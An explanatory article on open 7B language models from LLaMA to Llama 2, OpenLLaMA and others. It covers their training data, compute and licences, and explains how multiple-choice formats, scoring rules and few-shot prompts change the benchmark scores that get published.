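# LLaMA, OpenLLaMA and other open 7B language models: how to compare their benchmark results

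## What are the open 7B model families, and how are they related?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. A 7B model has about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Meta released two such models in 2023, LLaMA 7B in February and Llama 2 7B in July, and outside groups trained other 7B models. Some of these groups used Meta's published recipe to train on public data. OpenLLaMA, by two researchers at Berkeley, followed the recipe most closely.

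The models are nearly equal in size, and often in amount of training, so they are natural to compare on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). But a gap in scores is often unreliable evidence of better data or better methods. Two testers can get quite different scores from the same weights, the file of parameter values that a developer downloads. A gap of a point or two may come from the scoring rule, from chance, or from test questions that leaked into the training text. Sorting out these causes first requires knowing what each group trained, on what text, and how much of it anyone else can inspect.

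### Tokens, pretraining and compute

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) calls "pieces of words". Meta's tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. It uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from very small units and repeatedly merges the pairs that occur together most often. It splits every number into single digits and uses raw bytes for characters outside its vocabulary. Other developers train their own tokenizers, so a trillion tokens is not exactly the same amount of text for every model.

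Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters over a very large body of text so that each actual next token becomes more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text and has not been tuned to follow instructions or chat. To get an answer from it, a tester writes a prompt whose natural continuation is the answer. A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, while a few-shot prompt includes some, which leave the parameters unchanged. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) used between 1 and 64 examples in its few-shot prompts.

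The cost of pretraining depends mainly on the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens, D. The usual estimate of the arithmetic operations is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

and it goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the pass costs 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, costs about twice as much, or 4N. The sum is 6N for every token. D is the number of tokens that the training run uses, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines it, so a document that the model processes twice counts twice. This count is the model's token budget.

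LLaMA 7B has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on one trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 6.7 × 10⁹ × 10¹² ≈ 4 × 10²² operations. Llama 2 7B is about the same size and was trained on twice as many tokens, so its training took about 8 × 10²² operations.

Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers) out of the formula's N, while the later Chinchilla study counted all parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference at length. The choice hardly matters at 7B, because 32,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each make about 0.13 billion parameters, or 2 percent of the model. The formula also leaves out computation that grows with the context length, the amount of text the model can take in at once. By Kaplan and colleagues' expression, including it would add about 4 percent for LLaMA 7B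 and about 8 percent for Llama 2 7B. The estimate is good enough for comparing compute budgets, where the interesting differences are factors of two or more.

### Meta's two models

Meta trained LLaMA 7B on far more text than research at the time recommended for a model of its size. The 2022 Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues, which examined how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and tokens, recommended about 200 billion tokens for a 10B model. LLaMA 7B was trained on five times as many tokens, though it has a third fewer parameters.

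A company that expects heavy use might train a small model for longer because training happens once, while every token processed in use needs a forward pass, which takes computation proportional to N. By the 6ND estimate, the 10B model in the Chinchilla example takes 1.2 × 10²² operations to train, less than a third of what LLaMA 7B takes. In use, however, it needs 20 billion operations per token, against about 13 billion for LLaMA 7B. If the two models were equally good, a rough estimate is that LLaMA 7B's savings in use would offset its extra training after roughly 4 trillion tokens. Touvron and colleagues also found that their 7B model was still improving after a trillion training tokens.

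Llama 2 7B, described in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), keeps LLaMA 7B's tokenizer and most of its architecture. It doubles the context length from about 2,000 to about 4,000 tokens and the training budget from one trillion to two trillion tokens. (The 40 percent increase reported in the paper is relative to the 1.4 trillion tokens used for the largest LLaMA models.) Touvron, Martin and colleagues also cleaned the data more thoroughly and changed the data mixture (the sources of the text and the share of each).

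The first LLaMA paper lists seven data sources and their shares. The Llama 2 paper describes its data only as a new mix from publicly available sources, without data from Meta's products, in which the most factual sources got extra weight. The number of training tokens, the data mix and the context length all changed between the two models, and nobody outside Meta can rebuild the second mix to measure the effect of each change separately.

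### Licences and reproductions

Meta released LLaMA under a noncommercial research licence and decided case by case who could have the weights. It shared code and described the training data but did not release it. Many projects still built on LLaMA. Two months after the release, the software developer Simon Willison took the number of these projects as a sign of "a strong desire for a fully openly licensed alternative".

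The first step towards an open reproduction of LLaMA was RedPajama, a public rebuild of LLaMA's training data with about 1.2 trillion tokens, which Together AI and several academic partners released in April 2023. According to Together AI's *RedPajama training progress at 440 billion tokens* (2023), the aim was to train the whole LLaMA suite under a permissive licence that would allow commercial use. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team made the dataset and where they had to guess. Meta had used five snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which ones, and had filtered them with a classifier that it described only briefly. The RedPajama team picked its own five snapshots, trained its own classifier, and set the cut-off to keep about as much text as in LLaMA's data. It also removed Books3, a collection of books that Meta had used,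 because of copyright problems. RedPajama is therefore close to LLaMA's data but not identical, and its makers call it a best-effort reproduction.

OpenLLaMA was trained on this dataset. Its developers, Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu of Berkeley AI Research, released a first 7B preview trained on 200 billion tokens, which Willison (2023) noted on 3 May. Users found that the tokenizer did not preserve line breaks, so the developers retrained it and restarted the run, according to the release log in openlm-research's *OpenLLaMA* (2023). They released the final version, trained on one trillion tokens and now known as v1, on 7 June.

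A month later they released v2 and changed the training data to web text from RefinedWeb (the dataset behind a rival model, Falcon), code from the StarCoder dataset, and the Wikipedia, arXiv, books and Stack Exchange parts of RedPajama. The v1 tokenizer merges consecutive spaces into one, which makes v1 unsuitable for writing code, so the developers recommend v2 for coding tasks.

Geng and Liu say they copied LLaMA's architecture, context length, learning-rate schedule and other settings exactly. They describe the dataset as the only difference, though they also trained their own tokenizer and used Google's TPU v4 chips instead of the Nvidia A100s Meta had used. OpenLLaMA 7B v1 is still closer to LLaMA 7B than any other 7B model of the period, so it is the natural one to compare with it.

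The RedPajama team trained its own model, RedPajama-INCITE 7B, on the same data, partly to test how well the dataset matched Meta's. The team used Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory whose older V100 chips lack the number format that stable training recipes now rely on. As a result, they had to lower the learning rate to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴ for LLaMA 7B. INCITE shares its data with OpenLLaMA v1, but because it departs from LLaMA's learning rate, which OpenLLaMA kept, it belongs with the independent models rather than the reproductions.

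| Model | Released | Tokens | Training data | Training hardware | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | February 2023 | 1 trillion | Seven public sources, described but not released | Nvidia A100, 82,432 GPU-hours | Noncommercial, for research |
| OpenLLaMA 7B v1 | June 2023 | 1 trillion | RedPajama | Google TPU v4 | Apache 2.0 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B v2 | July 2023 | 1 trillion | RefinedWeb, StarCoder data, parts of RedPajama | Google TPU v4 | Apache 2.0 |
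| RedPajama-INCITE 7B | 2023 | 1 trillion | RedPajama | 3,072 Nvidia V100 | Permissive open-source |
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 2 trillion | Undisclosed mix of public sources | Nvidia A100, 184,320 GPU-hours | Llama 2 Community License |

Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that permits commercial use and modification. Meta moved closer to these terms with Llama 2, released on 18 July 2023, eleven days after OpenLLaMA v2. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* allows commercial use, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release must ask Meta for permission. The agreement also forbids using the model or its output to improve any other language model. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Fortune (2023) that Llama 2 was "not a fully open source system", though far more open than what had come before.

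### Independent and later models

Other groups built 7B models in 2023 without trying to reproduce LLaMA. MosaicML trained MPT-7B, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 7B using data from RefinedWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages. A difference in benchmark scores between either model and LLaMA 7B has more possible causes than one between OpenLLaMA and LLaMA 7B, because MosaicML and the Institute each chose their own data and training settings.

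Models from different families can still have much of their training text in common. OpenLLaMA v2 took its web pages from Falcon's dataset and most of its other kinds of text from RedPajama. OLMo, a later model from the Allen Institute for AI, used Dolma, a dataset that includes the arXiv and Stack Exchange parts of RedPajama.

OLMo is one of the more open projects, which release their training data along with the weights. Meta released only the weights of its models, so outsiders can test them but cannot search the training text for test questions or train a variant with one thing changed. OpenLLaMA is more open than Meta's models. Its developers released the weights, their training software and some checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), and the training data was already public.

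Public data may still be copyrighted, as the removal of Books3 showed. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid such text altogether. They collected eight terabytes of text that is either in the public domain or licensed by the copyright holder for anyone to use, change and share. They trained two 7B models on this text, Comma v0.1-1T and Comma v0.1-2T, with one and two trillion tokens respectively. They released the collection, the filtered training mixture, the code for processing it and the checkpoints. Their tokenizer has 64,000 entries, twice as many as Meta's, so a Comma token probably covers somewhat more text on average.

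The two budgets let Kandpal and colleagues make what they call budget-matched comparisons, between models with about the same number of parameters and training tokens. They compared the model trained on the smaller budget with LLaMA 7B, MPT-7B, RedPajama-INCITE 7B and OpenLLaMA 7B, and the one trained on the larger budget with Llama 2 7B and a version of OLMo trained on two trillion tokens. To show more recent practice, they also included Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model trained on 36 trillion tokens, far more than any of the 2023 models.

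Meta's open-weight models are now called Muse. The largest has 816 billion parameters, and Meta released its weights in October 2026 under a custom licence with limited commercial terms (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) ranks it first among American open models but behind the best Chinese ones, and notes that Meta keeps its strongest models closed.

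### The benchmarks

Most published comparisons of these 7B models use a small set of tests. The model chooses among given answers in the first eight tests below and writes its own answer in the last three.

- MMLU: questions with four options each on 57 subjects, from the humanities and social sciences to mathematics and medicine.
- ARC: science questions from school exams, in an Easy set and a harder Challenge set.
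- HellaSwag: the start of a description of an everyday scene, with four possible continuations of which one makes sense.
- OpenBookQA: elementary science questions that call for a basic fact together with some general knowledge.
- CommonsenseQA: questions about everyday things and how they relate, with five options.
- WinoGrande: a sentence with a gap and two candidates to fill it, where only an understanding of the situation settles the choice.
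- PIQA: a practical goal and two ways of reaching it, one of which would work.
- BoolQ: a yes-or-no question about a short passage.
- TriviaQA: general-knowledge questions, which the model here answers without access to any documents.
- GSM8K: school mathematics problems in words that take several steps to solve.
- HumanEval: short programming tasks in Python, where the model gets a description of a function and automatic tests check the code it writes.

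Authors often average several of these tests under a heading such as commonsense reasoning, but the tests under that heading vary between papers. The LLaMA paper includes eight, one of which is BoolQ. The Llama 2 paper moves BoolQ to reading comprehension and replaces it with CommonsenseQA, which was run with seven solved examples in the prompt, while the other tests in the group had none. An average of the eight scores in the LLaMA paper therefore does not measure the same thing as the commonsense average in the Llama 2 paper.

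## How does a multiple-choice question become a score?

Given some text, a base model outputs a probability for every possible next token. A tester must use these probabilities to choose an option, then count how often the choice is right. There are two common ways of doing this, and on some tests their scores differ by more than 20 points for the same weights.

### The lettered and the completion format

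*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation standard proposed by the Allen Institute for AI, gives sample prompts in both formats. One question, from OpenBookQA, is the unfinished sentence "When standing miles away from Mount Rushmore". The four options are that the mountains seem very close, are boring, look the same as they do from nearby, or seem smaller than in photographs. The last option is correct.

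In the lettered format, the prompt contains the question, then the four options on separate lines labeled A to D, then the word "Answer:". The model processes this text once. The tester looks up the probability of each letter as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the model's choice. If it is the correct answer, the question counts as correct. Spacing matters because many tokenizers, Meta's included, have one token for a letter at the start of a line and another for the same letter after a space. OLMES therefore puts a space before each letter in the list of options, so that the list contains the same tokens that the tester looks up after "Answer:".

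In the completion format, the prompt contains only the question and "Answer:". The tester appends the text of each option in turn, which makes four texts, and runs the model on all of them. For each text the tester reads off the probability of every token in the option, given everything before it. The product of these numbers is the probability of the whole option. Since the products are tiny, testers work with natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

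ln P(answer | question) = ln P(token 1 | question) + ln P(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

In the completion format, the model processes each option without the others, so their order cannot affect the result. Order can affect the result in the lettered format, so *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) runs every lettered question twice, with the options in their original order and in reverse. However, the completion format cannot properly handle an option such as "none of the above", which only makes sense alongside the other options.

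Gu and colleagues trace the completion format to the evaluation of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, whose developers got much better scores with it. The format is close to what a base model does in pretraining. WinoGrande needs a small variation, in which the tester puts each candidate into the gap and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the rest of the sentence, which is identical in both cases.

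### Four rules for ranking the answers

The completion format leaves one more decision open. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so long answers tend to lose to short ones whatever they say. Testers use four rules to rank the answers, three of which try to correct for this or for a related bias:

- raw log-probability: ln P(answer | question)
- per token: ln P(answer | question) / number of tokens in the answer
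- per character: ln P(answer | question) / number of characters in the answer
- ratio: ln [P(answer | question) / P(answer | "Answer:")]

Dividing by the number of tokens or characters is called length normalization. The ratio rule divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after the prompt "Answer:" alone, which measures how much the question raises that probability. An answer made of rare words has a low probability after any prompt, and the ratio cancels this out. In information theory, this quantity is called pointwise mutual information.

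The table below applies the rules to the Mount Rushmore question. The log-probabilities are invented, every word counts as one token, and bold marks the answer each rule selects.

| Answer | Tokens | Characters | Raw | Per token | Per character | After "Answer:" alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the mountains seem very close | 5 | 29 | −12.0 | −2.40 | −0.414 | −14.0 | 2.0 |
| the mountains are boring | 4 | 24 | **−10.0** | −2.50 | −0.417 | −13.0 | 3.0 |
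| the mountains look the same as from up close | 9 | 44 | −14.4 | **−1.60** | **−0.327** | −16.4 | 2.0 |
| the mountains seem smaller than in photographs | 7 | 46 | −16.1 | −2.30 | −0.350 | −21.1 | **5.0** |

The raw rule picks the shortest answer. Both forms of length normalization pick the third, because it has many common words that are each easy to predict. Only the ratio rule picks the correct answer, which is improbable on its own but becomes about 150 times (e⁵) more probable given the question, compared with 7 to 20 times for the others.

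Researchers differ somewhat on whether length normalization should count tokens or characters. Some favor characters because the number of tokens in an answer depends on the tokenizer. Gu and colleagues reply that this hardly matters when ranking one model's answers, since the tokenizer stays the same. They also note that on BoolQ, dividing by characters changes the balance between "yes" and "no" merely because "yes" is one letter longer. The two methods give similar scores on most tests.

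### The effect on LLaMA 7B

LLaMA 7B scores 57.2 percent on OpenBookQA in Meta's paper. Meta used the ratio rule for OpenBookQA and BoolQ, and normalized answer likelihoods by character count on most other tests. The OpenLLaMA developers ran the same weights through EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a program that runs many benchmarks under fixed evaluation protocols. A protocol is everything that turns a model and a test set into a score, from the prompt to the software version. In the harness, LLaMA 7B gets a raw OpenBookQA score of 29 percent and a character-normalized score of 41 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent.

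openlm-research describes its results for LLaMA as slightly different from Meta's and puts this down to evaluation protocols. The explanation is surely right, but on this test the difference is 16 or 28 points. A reader who compared OpenLLaMA 7B's normalized score of 40 with Meta's 57.2 would conclude that the reproduction is far worse than the original. In the developers' own run, the two models are one point apart.

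Meta and the OpenLLaMA team may also have worded their prompts differently, so these numbers alone do not prove that the ranking rule caused the gap. Gu and colleagues provide the cleaner test. They ran Llama 2 7B with a fixed prompt and five solved examples, and changed only the rule:

| Test | Raw | Per token | Per character | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.8 | 45.0 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
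| ARC-Challenge | 48.4 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 54.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.5 | 68.4 | 72.7 | 74.2 |
| HellaSwag | 61.9 | 77.1 | 78.9 | 64.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 81.4 | 81.0 | 84.0 | 74.7 |
| PIQA | 76.7 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 62.9 |

On OpenBookQA, the choice of scoring rule alone changes the score by 24 points, and the rules rank in the same order as for LLaMA 7B. But on PIQA and HellaSwag, the ratio rule gives scores about 15 points lower than dividing by the number of characters. Gu and colleagues suggest that the ratio helps on OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA because their answers often contain unexpected wording, such as "Whirlpool bath" where most people would write "Bathtub".

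OLMES repeated the comparison on 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For all 15, the ratio rule gave the highest score on OpenBookQA and division by characters gave the highest on HellaSwag. On ARC-Challenge, the ratio rule was best for ten models and division by characters for the other five, which included the strongest models. OLMES therefore fixes one rule for each test. Using these fixed rules instead of the best rule for each model lowers the average score across models by at most 1.1 points on any test.

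Changing the scoring rule can change many individual answers even when it barely changes the total score, because a model can get different questions right under each rule. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), three scoring rules agreed on the chosen option only about 60 percent of the time. That paper uses its own test items, so the figure may not carry over to the standard benchmarks.

### One test, many published scores

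Evaluators can choose between two formats and four ranking rules, and can pick their own examples, so it is not surprising that published scores disagree. Gu and colleagues collected ARC-Challenge results from six places: Hugging Face's public Open LLM Leaderboard, the papers on Llama 2, Falcon, OLMo and Mistral 7B (a 2023 model from the French company Mistral AI), and the model card (a short technical description) of Llama 3. The last row shows their own results under OLMES.

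| Published in | Solved examples | Format and rule | MPT-7B | Falcon 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | Completion, per character | 47.7 | 47.9 | 53.1 | 60.0 |
| Llama 2 paper | 0 | Completion, per character | 42.6 | 42.4 | 45.9 | – |
| Mistral 7B paper | 0 | Probably completion, rule unclear | – | – | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Falcon paper | 0 | Completion, probably per character | – | 44.5 | 45.9 | 54.9 |
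| OLMo paper | 0 | Completion, ratio | 46.5 | 47.5 | 48.5 | – |
| Llama 3 model card | 25 | Lettered | – | – | 53.7 | – |
| OLMES | 5 | Better of the two formats | 45.7 | 49.7 | 54.2 | 78.6 |

Llama 2 7B's scores range from 43.2 to 53.7 before OLMES, and Mistral 7B's from 54.9 to 60.0. Llama 2 is ahead of Falcon by 1.0 to 5.2 points in every row that contains both models, but taking Falcon's score from the leaderboard and Llama 2's from Meta's paper would put Falcon two points ahead. Comparing within a row is much safer, though not entirely safe, because the Falcon paper has exactly the same score for Llama 2 7B as Meta's paper and may have copied it.

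Mistral 7B's 78.6 under OLMES is out of line with the other scores in its column because it is a lettered score. In the completion format, Gu and colleagues measured 59.6, close to the leaderboard's 60.0. The label "25-shot ARC-Challenge" doesn't show which format was used, because the leaderboard and Meta's Llama 3 model card both use 25 examples but different formats. For Llama 3 8B, the leaderboard lists 60.2 and the model card lists 78.6.

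### Is it fair to keep the better format?

OLMES tests every model in both the lettered and completion formats and keeps the higher score for each test, because either format alone misrepresents some models. Many 7B models of 2023 had not learned to answer with letters, a skill that appears late in pretraining. Falcon 7B scores 27.2 on ARC-Challenge in the lettered format, hardly better than guessing, but 49.7 in the completion format, so it can clearly answer some of the science questions. Llama 3 70B, by contrast, scores 93.7 in the lettered format and only 69.0 in the completion format.

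Still, the rule can have a large effect on the gap between two models. The averages here cover the ten tests in OLMES:

| | Falcon 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, completion | 49.7 | 54.2 | 59.6 |
| ARC-Challenge, lettered | 27.2 | 52.6 | 78.6 |
| Average, completion | 66.9 | 68.8 | 72.6 |
| Average, lettered | 33.8 | 55.7 | 75.5 |
| Average, better format on each test | 66.9 | 69.0 | 79.1 |

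On average, Mistral 7B leads Llama 2 7B by 3.8 points in the completion format, 19.8 in the lettered format and 10.1 under the OLMES rule. The rule uses Mistral's lettered score on six of the ten tests, but Llama 2's on only one, MMLU. The 10.1-point lead therefore combines a difference in knowledge with a difference in the ability to compare listed options and name one.

Whether it is fair to use each model's better score from the two formats, as OLMES does, depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing a model to build on may well want to give credit for the ability to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the better score is a reasonable estimate of what each model can do. Someone asking whether one training dataset taught a model more science than another should compare the models in the same format, preferably one that both can handle. The choice makes little difference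 for the older models. MPT-7B, Falcon 7B, RedPajama-INCITE 7B and the first OLMo 7B all do better in the completion format on all ten tests, so for them the OLMES rule gives the same scores as using that format throughout.

Taking the higher of two scores also inflates the result slightly. If a model were equally good in both formats, one score would still come out higher by chance, and that score would be reported. On ARC-Challenge, which has 1,172 questions, this adds roughly estimated gains of less than a point, which is small compared with the effect of the format itself.

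The better format depends on the test as well as the model. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 more recent models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families without solved examples. On ARC-Challenge, the models averaged 77.8 with letters and 41.5 with completion. On HellaSwag, they averaged 34.4 with letters and 70.8 with completion. PIQA and WinoGrande also favoured completion, while MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA favoured letters. A likely reason is that HellaSwag consists of texts to continue, whereas many exam questions begin with "Which of the following" and are hard to answer without seeing the options. Adding up to ten solved examples narrowed the gaps but often did not close them.

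Lee and colleagues use a trained classifier to choose the format for each question, which raises scores. This is riskier than choosing one format for a whole test, because choosing the better format for each question using the answer key would count every question that either format gets right. The classifier's input includes "the index of the answer", and if that means the correct answer, part of the gain could come from choosing formats this way.

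A deeper objection is that the settings with the highest scores may not measure models best. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, criticize OLMES for choosing its settings by convention and by the accuracy they yield. They instead propose choosing settings under which scores rise steadily during training, are clearly above chance, and rank models in the same order from one checkpoint to the next. They varied eight aspects of the evaluation protocol on checkpoints of 26 existing models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on text in one of four European languages.

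In one comparison, they evaluated six Norwegian models, which differed only in their training data, under two protocols. Both protocols used five solved examples, but they differed in format, normalization, measure of success and averaging method. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of −0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The protocols disagreed about which model was better in 12 of the 15 pairs. A developer using these scores to choose training data would have picked a different dataset depending on the protocol.

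By the criteria of Qian and colleagues, the completion format won 76 percent of its comparisons with other formats on the 2B models. The other formats included a hybrid that lists the options without letters and scores their full text. On three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, completion's share fell to 61 percent, while the lettered format's rose from 20 to 38 percent. The evidence on the larger models is thin, with so few models and tests only in Finnish and Norwegian, but it suggests that completion remains a sound default at 7B, even though the lettered format often produces higher scores.

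### Solved examples and wording

The number of solved examples in the prompt matters because a base model has to infer from the prompt what kind of text should follow. In Qian and colleagues' study, five examples beat none in 70 percent of comparisons between otherwise identical protocols. The published ARC-Challenge scores for Llama 2 7B are consistent with this: it has 53.1 on the leaderboard with 25 examples and 45.9 in Meta's paper with none, although both divided by the number of characters. Other details of the prompts may differ, so the examples may not account for the whole 7-point gap. OLMES uses five examples, on the grounds that adding more rarely makes a meaningful difference.

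The choice of examples matters less, as long as they are chosen carefully. Gu and colleagues picked theirs by hand, leaving out ambiguous questions and avoiding a run of examples with the same correct letter. When they replaced three of the five examples for OpenBookQA, Llama 2 7B's score fell from 57.8 to 55.2. Its scores on ARC-Easy and PIQA changed by less than a point.

Small changes of wording had even less effect. Gu and colleagues replaced "Answer" with "Correct answer", added a blank line before it and changed the punctuation after the option letters. Llama 2 7B's score went from 57.8 to 57.2 on OpenBookQA and from 84.0 to 84.4 on ARC-Easy, well within the standard errors of 2.2 and 1.2 points. But these were mild variations on a sensible prompt. Earlier work they cite reported differences of up to 80 percent from formatting and examples, and Gu and colleagues also expect larger effects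 from unnatural prompts or randomly drawn examples.

### Protocols in use in 2026

There is still no single standard. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, from November 2026, describes both formats as common. OLMES remains in use as software, but the Allen Institute has partly moved away from keeping the better format. The evaluation suite in *Olmo 3* (2025) assigns a format to each test, with letters for ARC and completion for HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the same suite. These choices agree with what Lee and colleagues found about the tests, and they are fair to current 7B models, which can all answer with letters. But Falcon 7B or MPT-7B would score close to chance on ARC with this suite.

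A separate easy suite is available for smaller or less trained models. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses the suite's question-answering part, which ranks answers by summed log-probability and includes MMLU in the completion format. In June 2026 Ai2 introduced another tool, olmo-eval, for testing a model repeatedly during development. Ai2's *olmo eval* (2026) describes OLMES as the institute's previous project on the problem.

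EleutherAI's harness is also still changing. Version 0.4.12 of *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026), released on 11 May, includes a long list of corrections. The harness had been dropping the body of the question from prompts for RACE, a reading test that also appears in the LLaMA paper. It had also damaged answers that contained brackets in the science test GPQA. A score from the harness is therefore hard to interpret without the version number, even if the name of the test has stayed the same.

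Version 0.5 of the LM Evaluation Harness adds ready-made prompt formats, according to its *Migration Guide*. A tester can switch a test from the lettered format to the completion format by adding a word to the command, which makes it easy to run both but also to run the wrong one by mistake. The harness's documentation page *Prompt Formats* recommends the lettered format for standard benchmarks and names HellaSwag as an example. Llama 2 7B scores 41.4 on HellaSwag in the lettered format and 78.9 in the completion format, according to Gu and colleagues.

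Other projects use other combinations. *Global PIQA* (2025), a version of PIQA in more than 100 languages, uses the completion format for base models and divides by length in bytes, the units in which computers store text. It has models tuned to follow instructions write out their answers. Some researchers are now trying to standardize how protocols are recorded instead of the protocols themselves. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a shared file format that stores each score with who produced it and how. Such a record would have shown why LLaMA 7B has both a 57 and a 29 on OpenBookQA, though it would not have made the two scores comparable.

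## What did Meta report for its two 7B models, and where did the second improve?

The Llama 2 paper (Touvron et al.) reports scores for both of Meta's 7B models. Meta tested both models with its internal software, so their scores should be easier to compare than scores from different laboratories. The table lists twenty tests, ordered by the change in score from LLaMA 7B to Llama 2 7B.

| Test | Solved examples | LLaMA 7B | Llama 2 7B | Change |
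|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 7 | 33.6 | 57.8 | +24.2 |
| MMLU | 5 | 35.1 | 45.3 | +10.2 |
| SQuAD | 0 | 60.0 | 67.2 | +7.2 |
| AGIEval (English) | 3–5 | 23.9 | 29.3 | +5.4 |
| NaturalQuestions | 5 | 22.0 | 25.7 | +3.7 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 11.0 | 14.6 | +3.6 |
| MBPP | 3 | 17.7 | 20.8 | +3.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 0 | 72.8 | 75.2 | +2.4 |
| HumanEval | 0 | 10.5 | 12.8 | +2.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 3 | 30.3 | 32.6 | +2.3 |
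| TriviaQA | 5 | 70.4 | 72.1 | +1.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 0 | 57.2 | 58.6 | +1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 0 | 76.1 | 77.2 | +1.1 |
| BoolQ | 0 | 76.5 | 77.4 | +0.9 |
| QuAC | 0 | 38.9 | 39.4 | +0.5 |
| MATH | 4 | 2.9 | 2.5 | −0.4 |
| SIQA | 0 | 48.9 | 48.3 | −0.6 |
| WinoGrande | 0 | 70.1 | 69.2 | −0.9 |
| PIQA | 0 | 79.8 | 78.8 | −1.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0 | 47.6 | 45.9 | −1.7 |

In SQuAD and QuAC, the model answers questions about a given passage, and QuAC's questions form a conversation. NaturalQuestions contains questions people typed into a search engine. AGIEval is a collection of standardized exams such as the SAT and the LSAT, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of reasoning tasks on which earlier models did badly. MATH has harder problems than GSM8K, MBPP is a second set of short Python tasks, and SIQA covers people's motives and reactions in social situations.

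Llama 2 7B is ahead of LLaMA 7B on 15 of the 20 tests, and the median change is a gain of 2 points. Only four changes are larger than 5 points. The two largest, on CommonsenseQA and MMLU, probably come partly from a new ability to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter and partly from new knowledge. The MMLU gain is about 6 points in science and mathematics, 9 in the humanities, 13 in the social sciences and 14 in the remaining subjects, which include business and medicine.

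The gain on SQuAD grows from 7 to 10 points when the prompt contains one solved example. AGIEval also tests reading, through SAT English questions given with and without the passage. LLaMA 7B scores 33.0 with the passage and 32.5 without it, so it apparently makes almost no use of the passage. Llama 2 7B scores 43.2 with the passage and 37.4 without it. Both results are consistent with Llama 2 7B being better at using text in its prompt, though many AGIEval scores at this size are close to chance.

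With one attempt per task, the HumanEval score rises from 10.5 to 12.8, or about four more tasks out of 164. Meta also estimated how often at least one of 100 more varied attempts would pass the tests, and that score rises from 36.5 to 45.6. Llama 2 7B can therefore solve noticeably more tasks than LLaMA 7B, but it seldom does so on the first try.

These scores are now very low. Epoch AI's *Llama 2-7B* gives the model 84 on an index that combines many benchmarks, ranking it 234th of 248 models. Epoch AI's *LLaMA-7B* lists the older model at 78, in 237th place. The top model on the index scores 173, and the best GSM8K score Epoch lists is 95 percent.

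### The commonsense average

The Llama 2 paper has a summary table with eight columns, some for single benchmarks and some for group averages. Llama 2 7B is ahead of LLaMA 7B in all eight. Under "Commonsense Reasoning" the average rises from 60.8 to 63.9. The eight scores behind it, in the order CommonsenseQA, ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA, HellaSwag, SIQA, WinoGrande, PIQA and ARC-Challenge, are:

LLaMA 7B: (33.6 + 72.8 + 57.2 + 76.1 + 48.9 + 70.1 + 79.8 + 47.6) / 8 = 486.1 / 8 = 60.8

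Llama 2 7B: (57.8 + 75.2 + 58.6 + 77.2 + 48.3 + 69.2 + 78.8 + 45.9) / 8 = 511.0 / 8 = 63.9

The sum rises by 24.9 points, and CommonsenseQA accounts for 24.2 of them. Without that test the averages are:

LLaMA 7B: 452.5 / 7 = 64.6

Llama 2 7B: 453.2 / 7 = 64.7

Llama 2 7B averages about three points higher than LLaMA 7B on the eight commonsense reasoning tests, mainly because of a very large gain on CommonsenseQA. On the other seven tests the two models score about the same, with Llama 2 slightly lower on four. The CommonsenseQA gain is a real change in how the model handles that test, but the average in the summary table can make it look like a modest improvement in commonsense reasoning generally.

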